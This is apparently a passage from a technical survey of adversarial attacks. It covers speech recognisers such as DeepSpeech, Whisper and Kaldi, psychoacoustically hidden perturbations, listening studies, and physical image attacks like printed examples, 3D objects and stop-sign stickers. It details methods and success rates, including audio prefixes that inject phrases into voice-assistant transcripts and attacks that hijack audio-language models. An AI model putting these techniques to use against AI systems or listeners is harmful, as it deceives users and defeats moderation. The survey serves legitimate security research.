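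Markert, Mirdita and Böttinger (2022), in *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems*, reran the attack on a later version of DeepSpeech in English and German, with 40 attempts per test in each language. The attack always succeeded when the target was about as long as the original sentence, half as long, or the same sentence with a negation word inserted. When the target was 50% longer than the original, one attempt in 40 failed in each language. The attack generally needed fewer steps against the German recogniser. This may not be due to the language itself, because the German system was trained on about 160 hours of speech, compared with 1,000 for the English one, and had nearly twice the word error rate.

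### A quieter second stage

Minimising the CTC loss uses part of the perturbation on letters that DeepSpeech already transcribes correctly. Suppose the target is "open the door" and DeepSpeech outputs "open the doer". Only one letter still has to change, but the CTC loss also falls if the other letters become more certain, so the search keeps adjusting the perturbation to raise the probability of every letter.

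Carlini and Wagner therefore added a second stage with a margin loss, similar to the one in their attack on image classifiers. They took the adversarial example from the first stage and noted the most likely symbol in each frame. This fixes an alignment, so every frame now has one target symbol. If y holds the network's scores for a frame and t is the frame's target symbol, the loss for that frame is

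ℓ(y, t) = max( (largest score among the other symbols) − yₜ , 0 )

If "o" is the target with a score of 0.3 and "e" leads with 0.6, the loss is 0.3. Once "o" overtakes "e", the loss is zero and the search stops optimising that frame. The paper prints the two terms inside the bracket in reverse order, which would make the loss zero while the target symbol trails and positive once it leads, but the surrounding text makes the intended order clear.

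Each frame also gets its own weight instead of the single constant c, because some characters are harder to produce than others. A constant large enough for the hardest characters would be too large for the rest.

The second stage lowered the mean from −31 to −38 dB, which more than halves the peak of the perturbation, but the resulting perturbations are guaranteed to work only against a greedy decoder. A beam search adds up alignments that the second stage ignores, and its output was often close to the target but not identical.

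### Music, silence and very fast text

The same method works for less natural combinations of sound and text, at different costs:

| Original sound | Target | Mean level of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Another sentence, first stage only | −31 dB |
| Speech | Another sentence, both stages (greedy decoder) | −38 dB |
| Speech | Silence | below −45 dB |
| Speech | 50 characters per second | −18 dB |
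| Classical music | A sentence | −20 dB |

DeepSpeech can output at most 50 characters per second because it produces one symbol per frame. Conversation at four words a second produces about half that. For music, Carlini and Wagner used five-second clips without speech and ran 20,000 steps.

Silence was the easiest target. Any run of blanks and spaces counted as silence, so the attacker only had to make one of those two symbols the most likely in each frame. This also helps explain why long recordings are easier to alter. A long recording contains many sounds, so the attacker can silence the unwanted ones and keep a sequence that is already close to the target, while in a short recording the attacker has to create sounds that were never there.

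### Why this worked when Houdini's targeted attack had not

Carlini and Wagner's first stage needs only the CTC loss, which Cisse and colleagues had also used, so the two attacks probably differ more in how they search. On DeepSpeech, the direction that lowers the loss fastest at the start soon stops helping, so an attacker has to recompute it many times, and Carlini and Wagner allowed thousands of steps. They also found a loud perturbation that worked first and then made it quieter. A search limited to quiet perturbations from the start may never find one that works.

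Houdini's formula may also have made the attack harder, because the bell-curve factor in its gradient can weaken the pull toward a very different sentence at the start of the search. The CTC loss is a logarithm, so its gradient stays strong even when the target is extremely improbable. This would fit Houdini's results, which came closest with similar-sounding phrases. But it is an inference, because the two teams attacked different recognisers and neither tried both losses in the same search.

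### Newer recognisers

Most new recognisers have replaced the recurrent network used in DeepSpeech with a transformer, in which any part of the recording can directly influence any other, but this did not remove the weakness. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on seven recognisers, with 100 recordings each. It succeeded every time on the five transformer-based ones, with a signal-to-noise ratio between 32 and 40 dB. At 35 dB, the speech has about 3,000 times the energy of the perturbation. Three of the five belonged to the wav2vec 2.0 family, which learns from unlabelled speech before it sees any transcripts. On the two recurrent recognisers, the attack succeeded on only 66% and 91% of recordings, with much louder perturbations.

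Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, found Whisper harder to fool with the unmodified attack, mainly because the first token was hard to change, so they doubled that token's weight in the loss. Their target was always "OK Google, browse to evil.com", and they counted an attempt as successful only if Whisper's transcript matched it exactly.

The success rate ranged from 52.9% to 100% across nine Whisper models, and about four in five attempts succeeded overall. Each model was tested on only 17 recordings, so a single recording changes its rate by almost six percentage points, and the differences between models mean little. The loudness figures are also inconsistent, because the paper states that it counts only attacks with an SNR above 30 dB but reports averages of 29.5 and 26.6 dB for the two largest multilingual models. Whisper is therefore harder to steer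 with a quiet perturbation than the other transformers, though most attempts still succeeded.

The same experiments included untargeted attacks, and Whisper's resistance to ordinary noise gave it little protection against them. The largest model had a word error rate of 32.6% with white noise as loud as the speech, and 34.1% with a PGD perturbation that had a ten-thousandth of the speech's energy (a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB).

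Multilingual Whisper models identify the language before they transcribe, which gives them a further weak point. Olivier and Raj used 30 steps of PGD to make Whisper mistake the language. For Armenian and Lithuanian, which are rare in its training data, the word error rate rose above 100%, and the output was mostly a nonsensical mixture of the true and the false language. They also used 70 sentences to compute a single 30-second perturbation, which had a similar effect on other recordings and raised the word error rate by 20 to 40 percentage points.

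### One sound for every recording

Carlini and Wagner left open whether universal perturbations exist for speech. Such perturbations do exist, but the early ones had to play over all of the speech, which is awkward if the attacker doesn't know when someone will talk or for how long. Playing a short sound, called a prefix, before the speech avoids this problem.

Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, built a 0.64-second audio prefix that makes Whisper transcribe nothing. Whisper stops transcribing when it produces a special end-of-transcript token, so the attacker only has to control the first token. Raina and colleagues used gradients to adjust the prefix until the end-of-transcript token was the most likely first token for as many training recordings as possible, and they capped the prefix's amplitude at 2% of full scale.

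Researchers computed one audio prefix for each of eight Whisper models and tested it on recordings that had not been used to compute it. Between 97.8% and 99.7% of the transcripts came out empty. A random sound of the same length had no effect. The attack failed mostly on long recordings. For the medium-sized model, the failures averaged 43 words and the successes 17. The prefixes often also worked on other collections of speech and when Whisper was translating.

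Raina and Gales extended the idea in *Controlling Whisper* (2024), where a short prefix makes the model translate speech into English even though the user has set it to transcribe. Both attacks depend on Whisper's special tokens, and neither lets the attacker choose the words.

### GhostPrefix

Liu and colleagues removed that restriction. GhostPrefix has three modes, which differ in the transcript that the attacker wants:

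| Mode | Desired transcript | Result with audio files | Result over the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | A chosen phrase, then the real speech | 97.6% success, 13 models | 91.5% success, 3 models |
| Targeted | A chosen sentence and nothing else | 93.4% success, 8 models | 89.5% success, 2 models |
| Untargeted | Anything wrong | 118% word error rate, 8 models | Not tested |

In the prompted mode, the training target is the attacker's phrase followed by the model's own transcript of the clean speech, so training penalises any prefix that damages the rest of the sentence. With the phrase "Give me a wrong answer", the rest of the transcript differed from the clean version by an average of 8.2% of its words. The difference was between 10% and 21% on Whisper and at most about 4% on the other recognisers.

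The targeted mode works much like muting. The prefix makes the decoder write the attacker's sentence and then the end marker, so the model never transcribes the real speech. A CTC recogniser has no such stopping point and labels each frame largely by the sound around it, which probably explains why all eight models in this test are encoder-decoder designs. The eight individual results average 94.4%, a point higher than the figure Liu and colleagues state. The lowest was 83.9%, for Whisper's large-v3 model.

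Replacing a whole transcript also takes a longer prefix and a higher amplitude limit than adding a phrase. The targeted prefixes lasted 1.75 to 3 seconds, while the prompted ones lasted 1 to 1.5 seconds. On Whisper's large-v3-turbo model, the success rate of a prompted prefix fell from 93% at one second to 59% at three quarters of a second and 8% at half a second.

The untargeted mode needed a different loss. Liu and colleagues first tried to make the correct tokens less likely, but this produced a word error rate of only 16% on large-v3. When they pushed the encoder's internal representation of the sound as far as possible from its normal value, the rate rose to 103%. The average of 118% is high largely because two models from the Omnilingual family reached 151% and 181%. The six Whisper models were all close to 100%.

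For the over-the-air tests, they trained the prefixes to survive room acoustics and started them from everyday sounds such as a notification tone. A phone played the speech, a laptop recorded it, and a separate loudspeaker played the prefix. In the office and apartment tests, the loudspeaker was 20 centimetres from the laptop for the prompted mode and 10 centimetres for the targeted one. The averages also include tests in a car, where the success rates fell to between 73% and 83% at 40 to 50 miles per hour. The attack also worked against Whisper's base model when five people spoke freely. These results are strong for a sound computed without knowledge of the speech, but the loudspeaker was within arm's reach of the microphone and the attackers knew the models' parameters.

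Liu and colleagues also tested how other software responded to two altered transcripts. An open-source voice assistant, asked for the capital of the United States, received the injected request for a wrong answer and replied "Albuquerque, New Mexico". A note-taking tool recorded the cancellation of a meeting that nobody had cancelled. Zoom's transcription, which was running during the first test, did not contain the injected phrase. This suggests that the prefix did not work on Zoom's recogniser. Liu and colleagues take it as a sign that the prefix is inconspicuous to people, but a transcript cannot show what a listener would notice.

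### Perturbing speech while someone is talking

A prefix does not depend on what the speaker says. A perturbation fitted to the words should disrupt transcription more, but the speaker has finished saying them by the time the attacker has computed it. Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021), in *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, solved this by training a network to predict the perturbation. The network takes the last two seconds of speech and outputs half a second of sound to play half a second later. Since many different words could follow, training favours a sound that would disrupt most of them. One pass through the network takes 0.014 seconds, compared with more than three seconds for PGD.

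The sound peaks about 42 dB below the speech. It raised DeepSpeech's word error rate from 11.3% to 80.2%, while white noise at the same level raised it only to 12.8%. When Chiquier and colleagues played each speaker the sound computed for another, the rate fell to 35.0%, so the network adapts to the speech it receives. As expected, PGD did more damage, reaching 100.9%, because it had access to the whole recording.

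Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, added a prediction of the coming words. Their system first transcribes the opening seconds of a recording. Llama 3 8B, a small language model, then continues the text by up to 15 tokens. A network combines the audio, the transcript and the predicted words to produce a perturbation for the next three seconds, at an SNR of 20 dB. The table gives the word error rate of the recogniser, a large wav2vec 2.0 model, when the attacker hears one second of speech before acting, with and without a delay for computation.

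| Attack | No delay | Delay of 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.05% | 2.02% |
| Audio and predicted words | 35.63% | 18.89% |
| Audio and actual words | 23.53% | 21.42% |
| Audio only, same network | 15.15% | 14.52% |
| Audio only, rebuilt from Chiquier and colleagues | 12.23% | 5.34% |
| One fixed perturbation for all recordings | 17.37% | 17.21% |
| PGD with the whole recording | 17.01% | 14.58% |

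The headline figure of 35.63% is severe, because the perturbation covers only three seconds of each recording. In sentences of 6 to 15 words, the median error rate was 93.3%. But the headline figure applies only if the computation takes no time. The computation actually took about 0.66 seconds, nearly all of it for the language model, so one second is the only realistic delay of those tested. At that delay, the best result for any length of opening was 18.95%, and the lead over a fixed perturbation was between one and eight percentage points.

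### Why did the attacker with the whole recording do worse?

Xie and colleagues conclude that the predicted words make up for the missing audio, and call PGD a ceiling for attacks that use gradients alone. But PGD's lower score cannot be due to a lack of information, because it had the complete recording and the correct transcript. It could also change the same three seconds by the same amount, so it could have produced any perturbation that the network did. A perfect search would have found one with a loss at least as high as the network's.

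The PGD baseline was almost certainly not fully optimised. It ran for 40 steps of fixed size, with no mention of restarts, and Croce and Hein found that a fixed step size is one cause of inflated robustness claims for image classifiers. In the same test, the fixed perturbation, computed without any knowledge of the recording, scored slightly higher than PGD, which would be very unlikely if PGD had come close to the best solution. The trained networks also had the advantage of having learned from about 28,500 recordings what disrupts this recogniser, while PGD had to start afresh on each one.

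Other studies support this, although their attackers could change the whole recording. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) used PGD to raise DeepSpeech 2's word error rate to 100% at 25 dB, a quieter perturbation than Xie and colleagues allowed. Olivier and Raj made a large wav2vec 2.0 model transcribe recordings as the exact sentences they chose at 32 dB, but they used 5,000 steps. They also found that transformers resisted PGD better than recurrent networks did but resisted Carlini and Wagner's attack less well, which suggests that PGD can get stuck on transformers. Running PGD for longer, with restarts or from the network's own perturbation, would show how much it could still improve.

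The benefit of prediction is also less clear than it appears from the first two columns. The actual words should help more than guessed ones, but without a delay they did worse. With an opening of one second and a delay of half a second, the audio-only network beat the full system by 19.57% to 16.26%. Xie and colleagues trained with one fixed random seed, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The experiment shows that text often helps this type of network, but not that accurate prediction is the reason.

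### Protecting speakers from transcription

Chiquier and colleagues built their system to let people talk in a room without a hidden microphone and a recogniser turning the conversation into text. The speaker is therefore the attacker, and an untargeted attack is enough. People who transcribed the protected speech made only 4% more errors than with clean speech. The attack disrupted the recogniser most on longer words, while it usually still transcribed "the" and "they" correctly. This suits the purpose because common words reveal little.

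Raina and colleagues propose using the muting prefix to similarly protect recordings sent over a network, and Liu and colleagues suggest the same use for their technique. Raina and colleagues point out that such techniques can also be used to hide abusive speech from automatic moderation.

Protection is harder than attack in one respect, because the speaker does not know which recogniser the eavesdropper will use. On a wav2vec 2.0 model that Chiquier and colleagues had not trained against, the error rate was 28.0% instead of 80.2%, which leaves most of a conversation readable. The perturbations of Xie and colleagues barely affected a small Whisper model, whose error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal 4%. Testing in real rooms is also limited, since Chiquier and colleagues show only a few examples from two places. An eavesdropper who keeps the recording can cut off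 a protective prefix or try another recogniser later, so the protection has to work against systems that did not exist when the speaker used it.

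## Can people hear the perturbation?

In most listening tests, people identify the altered recording more often than chance when they can compare it with the original. Without the original, they judge recordings with the best-hidden perturbations to be clean almost as often as unaltered ones. How much people hear depends on where in the sound the perturbation lies, but the usual measures of its size don't account for this.

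### Why size is a poor guide

A limit on the perturbation's largest sample value (its L-infinity norm) does not account for the recording's loudness, so a perturbation that is inaudible behind a shout may be audible behind a whisper. Carlini and Wagner's decibel measure corrects for this by comparing the perturbation's peak with the recording's. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares their total energy instead, so it depends less on a single click.

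Both measures still weight noise in a pause the same as noise under a loud vowel. In *DOMPTEUR* (2021), Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues therefore used the segmental SNR, the average of separate ratios for 16-millisecond segments. None of these measures accounts for frequency. By a standard approximation of human hearing, a tone at 100 Hz needs about 25 times the amplitude of one at 3,300 Hz to be audible in a silent room.

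SNR can be a misleading guide to whether people hear a perturbation. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) used 25 listeners to compare an attack that keeps the perturbation's L2 norm small with one that follows a model of hearing. The second attack's perturbations had about 37 times as much energy relative to the speech (an SNR of 7 dB instead of 23), but listeners judged 36% of its recordings to be clean, compared with 14% of the first attack's.

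### Thresholds and masking

The hearing threshold is the quietest level at which a person can hear a sound of a given frequency in silence. A louder sound at a nearby frequency raises this threshold, an effect called frequency masking. MP3 compression uses this effect to discard sound that listeners would not notice is missing.

Suppose a recording contains a 60 dB tone at 1,000 Hz, and an attacker adds a 35 dB tone. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is 25 dB whatever the added tone's frequency, but whether a listener hears the tone depends on that frequency. At 1,100 Hz, the hearing threshold is about 3 dB in silence. The loud tone raises it to about 40 dB, according to the formulas used in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019), so a listener would not hear the added tone there. At 2,000 Hz, the loud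 tone has no effect and the threshold stays near 0 dB, so the added tone would be plainly audible.

Loud sounds also hide quieter ones just before and after them, which is called temporal masking. The ear needs time to recover after a loud sound, and delays in its processing cause a weaker masking effect before the sound. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) allows for masking up to 100 milliseconds after a sound and 20 milliseconds before it.

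An attacker can build these effects into the search for a perturbation. Qin and colleagues do it as follows:

1. They cut the original recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples and compute the energy at each frequency.
2. In each window, they look for maskers, which are peaks that exceed the threshold in silence and are the loudest sound in their frequency neighbourhood.
3. They combine the masking effects of all these peaks with the threshold in silence. This gives a threshold θ(k) for every frequency k.
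4. They compute the level p(k) of the perturbation in the same way, and add to the loss the average of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0) over all frequencies.

In the example, the 35 dB tone at 1,100 Hz adds nothing to the penalty, while a 45 dB tone would exceed the threshold by 5 dB. The attacker can therefore use as much energy as fits under the threshold without increasing the penalty. The threshold depends only on the original recording, so the attacker needs to compute it only once for the whole search.

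The calculation has to assume a playback volume, and Qin and colleagues set the loudest component of the recording to 96 dB. This choice matters because, according to their formulas, loud sounds mask higher frequencies disproportionately well. A 96 dB tone at 1,000 Hz masks anything at 1,100 Hz that is at least 12 dB quieter, but a 60 dB tone masks only what is at least 20 dB quieter. A perturbation that is just inaudible at the assumed volume could therefore become audible when the listener turns the volume down.

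### An attack on a hybrid recogniser

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues attacked Kaldi, a widely used open-source toolkit. Kaldi is a hybrid system that uses a neural network to estimate which speech sound each audio frame contains, then a hidden Markov model, an older kind of statistical model, to search for the most likely sequence of words.

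The attack starts with forced alignment, which finds the timing of the target sentence that best fits the existing sound. The attackers then compute the masking thresholds and backpropagate the gradient through the network and the feature extraction to the waveform. They scale the gradient at each time and frequency by how far the perturbation is below the threshold, with a factor of zero where no room is left, instead of adding a penalty to the loss. A setting λ lets the perturbation exceed the threshold by a chosen number of decibels.

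With λ at 20 dB and 500 steps, Kaldi's output had a word error rate of 64% against the target sentence when the attackers spaced the target evenly over the recording. Forced alignment reduced this to 36% and made the perturbation less audible by the researchers' own measure.

The paper's main success rate, 98%, comes from a test on 100 random pairs of speech recordings and target sentences, with up to 5,000 steps and λ set to 40 dB. A sound 40 dB above the threshold has 10,000 times the energy of one at the threshold, so the 98% rate does not apply to inaudible perturbations. The attack also succeeded in most cases at stricter settings, given enough steps. Among these, it failed most often on music with λ at zero, nine times in 100. Even with λ at zero, a perturbation may be audible, because a change at one frequency spills over into neighbouring frequencies.

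Schönherr and colleagues ran two listening tests, both in a soundproofed room with headphones. In the first, 22 people, none of them native English speakers, typed out what they heard in nine original recordings and nine adversarial ones. Their word error rate was 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the adversarial recordings. They also heard three perturbations without the speech, and nobody recognised any words in them.

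The second was a MUSHRA test, a standard way to rate audio quality. Listeners score several versions of a recording from 0 to 100 against a labelled original. The versions include an unlabelled copy of the original and a deliberately poor version, the anchor, which help to identify people who cannot hear the differences. Here the anchor was an adversarial example made without masking thresholds. After three exclusions, the remaining 27 listeners rated the masked versions significantly higher than the anchor but usually lower than the original. The masked versions often scored about as high as the original for only one of the nine sounds, a recording of birds.

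### An attack on an end-to-end recogniser

Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, an encoder-decoder recogniser from Google. They found it hard to reduce a loud perturbation to below the masking threshold while also fooling the network, so they split the search into two stages.

The first stage resembles Carlini and Wagner's attack. It takes 1,000 steps and lowers the limit on the perturbation's peak by 20% whenever the attack works. The second stage takes 4,000 steps, removes that limit and adds the masking penalty to the loss. The attackers raise the penalty's weight by 20% every 20 steps if Lingvo still outputs the target sentence, and lower it by 20% every 50 steps if it does not.

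The attack succeeded on all 1,000 recordings, with target sentences about as long as the originals. By comparison, Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without any error.

For the listening tests, 80 people were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and three who failed control questions were removed. Each person took part in one of three experiments with 20 tasks, using their own headphones, and could replay the recordings.

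| Question | Original | Masked attack | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recording: is there any noise? ("yes") | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Two recordings: which sounds more natural? (chose the original over the attack) | – | 66% | 82% |
| Two recordings: are they identical? ("yes", compared with the original) | 85% | 76% | 24% |

The masked perturbations were much harder to hear than Carlini and Wagner's. In the first experiment, the difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant. This experiment is the closest to a real attack, because the victim has no original to listen to. The second experiment shows that people could sometimes hear the perturbations. If they guessed whenever they heard no difference, a score of 66% means that they heard a difference in about a third of the trials.

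The perturbations also stopped working when Qin and colleagues passed the recordings through simulated rooms with echoes, so they computed new ones that had to work in many simulated rooms. In 100 rooms not used in the search, these produced the exact target 63% of the time, or 50% with the masking penalty added. Listeners heard noise in all of the examples made without the penalty and 83% of those made with it, compared with 6% of the originals. Qin and colleagues write that even these examples "do not play fully over-the-air". The 2019 experiments produced nearly inaudible perturbations and echo-resistant ones, but did not achieve both properties at once.

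### What the listening tests can establish

Schönherr and colleagues' transcription test measured whether listeners understood the words hidden in the perturbation, not whether they heard the perturbation itself. Its listeners may well have heard noise, as the lower ratings in the MUSHRA test suggest, but they could still follow the speech and had no idea that the noise carried a command. This may be enough for an attacker, since people are used to poor recordings. Ettenhofer and colleagues' listeners also transcribed the speech correctly every time, though one picked out a hidden word, "please", from the attack without masking.

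Whether listeners detect a perturbation depends on the question they are asked as well as on the perturbation. In Ettenhofer and colleagues' study, listeners judged 44% of the masked recordings identical to the original, and none of the unmasked ones. But when they had to pick the original from a pair, they were right 80% of the time for both attacks, which on its own would suggest that masking has no effect. Having to choose makes listeners act on even the slightest cue, whereas they can call two recordings identical if they are unsure.

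These listeners were also harder to fool than Qin and colleagues' listeners. They called 82% of the originals clean but only 36% of the masked recordings, although the attack used a more detailed model of masking. The two studies used different recognisers and gave different instructions. Ettenhofer and colleagues asked explicitly about "unusual noise, artifacts, manipulations", which makes listeners more suspicious, whereas Qin and colleagues did not explain the purpose of their study. The online player also displayed a small picture of each waveform, which may have revealed some of the perturbations.

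Equipment is another source of uncertainty. Researchers can control the headphones and background noise in a soundproofed room, but they usually test few people that way, while online studies reach more people but cannot control how or where they listen. About a third of Ettenhofer and colleagues' participants used loudspeakers. Eisenhofer and colleagues ran an online MUSHRA listening test with 355 people to check a defence that strips inaudible sound from the input. Whether participants used headphones or loudspeakers made very little difference to the ratings, but most perturbations in that test were loud, so the result may not apply to faint ones.

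### Recent listening studies

Schwarzer and colleagues took the earlier results as a sign that the standard masking thresholds are too high. They attacked denoisers, which remove background noise from speech, and lowered every threshold by 12 dB, or by 16 dB for the recordings in their listening study. Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers took an ABX test, as in the Houdini study, with 12 pairs of recordings. The listeners answered correctly 59% of the time. A cautious statistical test could not rule out guessing, though Schwarzer and colleagues acknowledge that a less strict one might.

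This study is some of the best evidence that perturbations can be nearly inaudible, because the listeners were experts and the thresholds were strict. But the attack only had to turn the denoiser's output into gibberish. When Schwarzer and colleagues tried to make a denoiser produce a chosen sentence, people could hear at most a faint trace of that sentence in the output. The study therefore leaves open whether an attacker could make a speech recogniser output an exact sentence under those thresholds.

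Three studies from 2026 found audible changes, though none of them attacked an ordinary speech recogniser with a masked perturbation:

- *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) attacks the components that turn speech into discrete codes for a language model. Its best method received a mean opinion score (an average of listeners' ratings) of 4.32 for intelligibility but only 3.01 for sound quality.
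- *GhostWord* (2026) uses a sound that triggers errors in a recogniser whose training data the attacker has tampered with. Twenty people tried to identify the altered word in 50 recordings, choosing from three words and "None". They were right 42.4% of the time, which the paper calls only modestly above guessing. With four options, guessing would give 25%, and over 1,000 answers a gap that large cannot be luck.
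- *Attacking UTMOS* (2026) targets a network that predicts how people would rate a recording. Fourteen listeners rated the altered recordings differently from the originals, even though the attack was designed to preserve their quality.

The last study also tested PESQ, a formula developed for telephone networks, as a cheaper substitute for listeners. PESQ compares an altered recording with the original and predicts its perceived quality. Its scores correlated at 0.90 with the listeners' ratings of individual recordings. Learned measures such as UTMOS are less reliable because an attacker can fool them too. When Schwarzer and colleagues optimised an attack against such measures, it produced noise that fooled them.

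Even a well-designed audio quality metric depends on which recordings it compares. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a PESQ score of 3.16 for perturbations disguised as reverberation, but the reference was a copy of the original with reverberation already added, so the score doesn't measure that part of the change. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) treats a limit on amplitude as enough to make a sound "effectively undetectable", but the sound plays before the speech starts, when almost nothing masks it.

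### How this differs from images

Research on images relies far more on norms than research on audio does. This is reasonable for the smallest image perturbations, which are barely large enough for an image file to record. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations of speech can peak at hundreds of times the smallest step in a sound file, so audio researchers cannot use the file format to argue that nobody will notice the perturbation.

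The argument also fails for images once the perturbation is larger, such as the 16 brightness levels used in attacks on commercial vision-language models. A norm gives the same value for a change in clear sky and an identical change in grass, where it is harder to see. Qin and colleagues suggest that image researchers, too, should build attacks around how people judge similarity.

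## Does a perturbation survive being printed, photographed or played aloud?

Many image perturbations survive being printed and photographed, and attackers who accept larger changes can make them work from many angles. It is harder to make a perturbation of speech survive being played aloud. Speech with an added perturbation, played through a loudspeaker, can make a recogniser output the exact sentence an attacker chose, but most attempts in real rooms have failed, and people can usually hear the perturbations that work.

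### From file to photograph

A printer cannot reproduce every colour, and a camera adds blur, noise and compression. Any of these can change a pixel by more than the perturbation does. To test whether perturbations survive, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed adversarial examples on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and cropped the pictures automatically. They then gave the pictures to Inception v3, the network they had used to compute the perturbations. They had not allowed for the camera when computing them. Each row of the table covers 102 randomly chosen images at a budget of 16 brightness levels.

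| Attack | Accuracy on the files | Accuracy on the photographs | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Many steps away from the correct label | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Many steps toward the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The destruction rate is the share of successful adversarial examples that the network classified correctly after they were printed and photographed. Accuracy on photographs of the unaltered images was between 71% and 80%.

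The attack that was most effective on the digital files was the least effective once the images were printed. Many small steps produce a fine pattern that depends on exact pixel values, while FGSM's cruder pattern tolerates more change. Choosing images that the network misread with high confidence raised the third attack's destruction rate to 87.5%. In separate simulations, changing the brightness and contrast had little effect on the perturbations, but blur, noise or JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of those computed in many steps.

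Kurakin and colleagues held the camera roughly straight in front of the page, in ordinary indoor light, so they did not test the effect of changing the viewpoint.

### Averaging over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, built the physical path into the search itself. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), looks for one perturbation that works on average over many random distortions. Let t be a distortion, such as a rotation combined with a change of brightness, drawn at random from a range T that the attacker chooses. The attacker then minimises

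average over t of [ L(t(x + δ)) + λ · d(t(x + δ), t(x)) ]

L is the loss for the target label, d measures the visible colour difference between the two distorted images, and λ sets the balance between L and d.

Suppose there are only two views, front and side. One perturbation has a loss of 0.1 from the front and 3 from the side, so the classifier gives the target label probabilities of 90% and 5%. Another has a loss of 0.6 in both views, which is a probability of 55%. An attacker who considers only the front view would choose the first. EOT minimises the average loss, so it selects the second, which averages 0.6 compared with 1.55 for the first and produces the target label in both views.

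If the distortions vary continuously, the attacker draws a new random batch of them at each step, averages the gradients and updates the perturbation once. The attacker must compute a gradient through every distortion, including the rendering of a three-dimensional object. Once the pose and lighting are fixed, each pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of pixels from the object's surface pattern plus a constant, so that gradient is easy to compute.

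Athalye and colleagues perturbed 1,000 flat images so that Inception v3 output a randomly chosen label in 96.4% of simulated views, which included rotation by up to 22.5 degrees, rescaling, shifting and added noise. For ten 3D models with 20 target labels each, the rate was 83.4%. They then 3D-printed two of the models, a turtle and a baseball, in colour and photographed each 100 times from different sides. The network classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and as a turtle in two, and the baseball as an espresso in 59 and as a baseball in ten. It had classified unperturbed prints of both objects correctly every time.

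Two objects are a small sample, but they prove that an adversarial example can work from nearly any side. However, the perturbation has to be larger. By the researchers' measure of colour difference, the 3D patterns changed about a hundred times as much as the flat images. EOT is also not guaranteed to work outside the chosen range. For the printed objects, that range covered every rotation, but the simulated camera distance varied by only a fifth.

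An attacker with a printer can use real photographs in place of simulated ones. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeats Kurakin's experiment but computes the loss from the network's outputs for photographs of the printouts. With perturbations limited to 2 to 16 brightness levels, accuracy often fell to zero. The test used only six images and needed 113 photographs taken by hand. The printer's distortion was a bigger obstacle than the camera's.

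### Does a moving camera defeat the attack?

Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) that physical attacks on road signs are harmless because a car sees a sign from changing distances. They printed altered stop signs on A4 paper, photographed them and ran the photos through YOLO, a detector that locates and labels objects in a scene. YOLO found signs altered by an iterative attack 45% as often as clean prints at half a metre, and 96% as often at 1.5 metres.

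The evidence was weaker than the title suggests. At 1.5 metres YOLO found only 28% of the clean prints, so the attack had few detections to suppress. Lu and colleagues also did not design their perturbations to work at several distances. One set, computed with FGSM on a sign classifier, had a coarser pattern and worked better from the greater distance.

In the same month, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, presented signs designed to keep fooling a classifier as the view changes. They averaged the loss over real photographs of a stop sign, taken from many positions, and over simulated changes. A mask confined the perturbation to a few patches on the sign, and a penalty kept it to colours that a printer can reproduce. People can easily see the resulting black and white stickers but have little reason to suspect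 them, because they look like graffiti or abstract art.

A sign classifier read a stop sign with art-like stickers as "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 tested combinations of distance and angle, at distances from 5 to 40 feet. When the researchers drove toward the sign at up to 20 miles per hour, the classifier made the same mistake in 84.8% of the sampled video frames. But they had cropped every picture to the sign by hand. With roughly random crops, the classifier answered "Speed Limit 45" only 70% of the time, though it made an error of any kind 90% of the time.

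In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the same pictures and videos. Both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. They argued that cropping a sign neatly and scaling it to a fixed size removes most of the effect of distance and angle, whereas a detector has to find the sign itself and rarely frames it exactly.

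The sticker researchers, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, answered in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) by attacking the detector YOLO v2. YOLO v2 divides each image into 361 cells and proposes five boxes per cell. They lowered the highest stop-sign probability among all 1,805 boxes, aiming to get it below the 25% threshold for reporting an object. They also varied the sign's position and size in the simulated scenes. The table shows how often the detectors missed the sign in video.

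| Detector and attack | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, poster over the whole sign | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| YOLO v2, stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, poster computed on YOLO v2 | 85.9% | 40.2% |

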